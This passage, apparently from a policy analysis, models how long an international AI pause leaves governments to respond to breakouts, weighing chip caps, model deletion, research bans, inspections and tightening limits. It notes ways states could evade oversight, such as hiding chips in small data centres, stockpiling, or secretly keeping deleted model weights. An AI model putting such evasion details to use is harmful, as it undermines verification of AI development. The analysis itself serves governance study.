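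The small-breach column assumes a research ban works perfectly. If methods kept improving threefold a year during the 18 months of argument, the final run would take three weeks instead of almost four months.

### The window shrinks while everyone complies

The time a cap leaves to respond can also shrink even if no one violates the cap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. A follower that secretly resumed its research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, because it gains less from copying the leader as the gap closes. If computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, catching up would take 8.6 months for a follower that started cheating after one year, and 5.7 months for one that started after two. Inspectors who took ten months to detect the cheating would therefore find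 it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

Gan also asks how long both governments would go on paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The monitoring has to become more intensive as the window shrinks, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In the main example this happens after 18.9 months:

| Change to the example | How long the agreement stays worth its cost |
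|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 months |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |

The inputs are illustrative, and the estimate only counts time until the follower overtakes the leader, which may be long before the follower's AI is dangerous. Still, it shows how much response time matters, since each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months.

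Deterrence is also a weaker standard than having time to respond. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. By the same formula, cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

### Two or three years on paper

A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of that month's Trump–Xi summit, would define the cap by AI breakout time. It would allow an AI only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. These include the ability to improve itself without human help and the ability to help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

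The proposal is modeled on the Iran deal but calls for more time to respond because AI progress is harder to predict. Existing models already help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability should go faster than the fifth before it. To be confident of one real year, the proposal favors planning for three, since a plan for one year might yield only four months.

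The proposal overstates the contrast with uranium, since most of the work of enrichment also comes early. The important difference is that AI helps build AI, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone build centrifuges. This difference is a good reason for a large safety factor.

The choice of one real year has a weaker basis. The proposal says that slow institutions need about that long to react, and concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, much as the Iran deal's year was a political choice. Under the assumptions in the first table, a year would be long enough for a strike prepared from scratch, which takes ten months including the delays, but too short for sanctions, which take 21 months.

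Even a threefold margin may not last long. If software progress continued at threefold a year, a nominal three years of warning would shrink to one after a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of progress from threefold to 60-fold a year, and at the top rate the three years would shrink to about 18 days over the same period. The proposal therefore includes a ban on research into more efficient methods. It would also require the authority running the pause to tighten the limits whenever such research leaks out.

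The authority could leave time to respond by lowering either the permitted capability or the number of chips. In the proposal's example, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many. Nobody has measured this tradeoff, so the authority would have to guess how far to cut the number of chips to offset a better model.

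### Deleting existing models

If a leaked method made training 20% more efficient, the authority might order companies to destroy their best permitted model and return to the previous one. The proposal would also start the pause by deleting some models, at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, though its author calls this a gut instinct. The companies have kept these models' weights private, so destroying them would set everyone back. It would also hurt competitors that rely on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

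Deletion cannot set AI capabilities back further than the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The proposal estimates that these models are six to eight months behind the leaders and that self-improving AI is one to two years away. Adding these gives 18 to 32 months until self-improving AI at the current pace, so deletion alone might not reach even the two-year target.

A government would also find it very hard to prove that it had deleted a model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because developers run many copies of the weights on different chips during training and repeatedly save the model. A developer could also keep a copy on a single drive, and could extract the weights from its own secure hardware more easily than an outsider could.

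A state that really deleted its copies of a model could train a replacement, because its researchers would remember the methods. If the original took 10^26 FLOP to train, retraining would take 29 days with 100,000 H100s, or about a year with 8,000. Deletion therefore adds substantial time only under a tight chip limit. A violator that had saved outputs from the deleted model might need less time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), distillation can produce comparable models with substantially less computing power.

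Deleting models would probably work reasonably well on companies whose government wanted it to succeed. It could make things worse if a government planned to cheat, because the honest side would have destroyed its best models and would be further behind if it later had to resume training. Scher and colleagues do not require deletion, partly because many models are already public.

### Whether states would accept a tightening limit

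States have agreed before to cut weapons they already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which led the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. But those governments knew the final numbers when they signed. Under the September proposal, governments would agree to future cuts without knowing their size, which would depend on discoveries not yet made.

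The Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent, because its members can speed up cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals without ratifying a new treaty. But industry had substitutes for most of those chemicals, while companies whose chips were switched off would have nothing comparable to use.

The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore restore the looser limit by withholding consent. Keeping the tighter limit in force until both agreed to relax it would protect the margin better. But it would also give the technical body much more power over both economies, so the two countries would be less likely to sign.

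Distrust adds to the problem. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. A falling limit would raise both questions again at every cut. A government that expected further cuts would also have a reason to hide chips early. Barnett warns of this kind of stockpiling before a ban.

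To keep breakout time constant, a limit of 8,000 H100s would have to fall to about 2,700 after a year of threefold progress and 900 after two, and each cut would make inspectors' job harder. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before any other part of enforcement. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a supermarket or hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres of at least that smaller size, compared with 335 to 1,325 that are a hundred times larger.

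Because of these difficulties, it may be better to write most of the cuts into the treaty at the start, in a published schedule that assumes a pessimistically fast rate of software progress. Governments could agree to cancel a cut if tests showed that progress had been slower. Companies could plan for the losses, and nobody would have to negotiate during an emergency.

### Ways to lengthen the window

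| Measure | Where it helps most | Main cost | Sign that the margin is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips | Open violations | Lost AI services and compensation for owners | Counted chips no longer match production and sales records |
| Lower capability ceiling | Every case, if states really delete the better models | Lost benefits from the best models | Open or permitted models match the ones that states deleted |
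| Limits on research | Hidden projects and long pauses | Controls on thousands of researchers, and lost discoveries | Legal training runs produce better models with the same FLOP |
| Faster inspection | Hidden projects | Money, lost secrecy and more false alarms | Inspectors miss planted test cases or find them later |
| Responses agreed in advance | Small breaches, and open violations if shutdown is automatic | Less freedom to negotiate, and interruptions after false alarms | Governments miss deadlines or keep granting exceptions |

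Agreeing on responses in advance probably requires the least sacrifice of any improvement, because governments can rehearse them without giving up any chips. But agreed responses do little against a hidden project, because the longest delay comes before anyone knows of the violation. Faster inspection can shorten that delay, but its cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of visits.

Cutting chips is the most dependable way to gain time against an open violation, and a production limit would help preserve that gain. The MIRI draft allows its council to cap yearly chip production so that members cannot build up the means for a quick breakout. By comparison, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity in Gan's model adds only 1.3 months to the 12-month window. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months, which is a reason to keep research secret,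 although Plan A requires publishing it.

A lower cap could in principle add years of warning, but it depends on deletion that nobody can verify. Research limits protect whatever margin the other measures have created. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so these limits would be especially hard to restore once they had failed. Governments can still correct refused inspections and weak enforcement.

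No instrument can measure breakout time directly, so governments would have to watch for the signs in the last column. As one such check, the MIRI draft has its technical body test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to change the limits. Barnett expects no clear warning before a point of no return, so he recommends acting early. Governments could follow that advice by deciding in advance which test result would trigger which cut.

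If a test showed that 5 × 10^25 FLOP now achieved what used to take 10^26, the open violator with 100,000 H100s would need 14.5 days instead of 29. To keep a seven-day strike possible, other governments would then have to halve its number of chips or reach their decision in four and a half days instead of 14.
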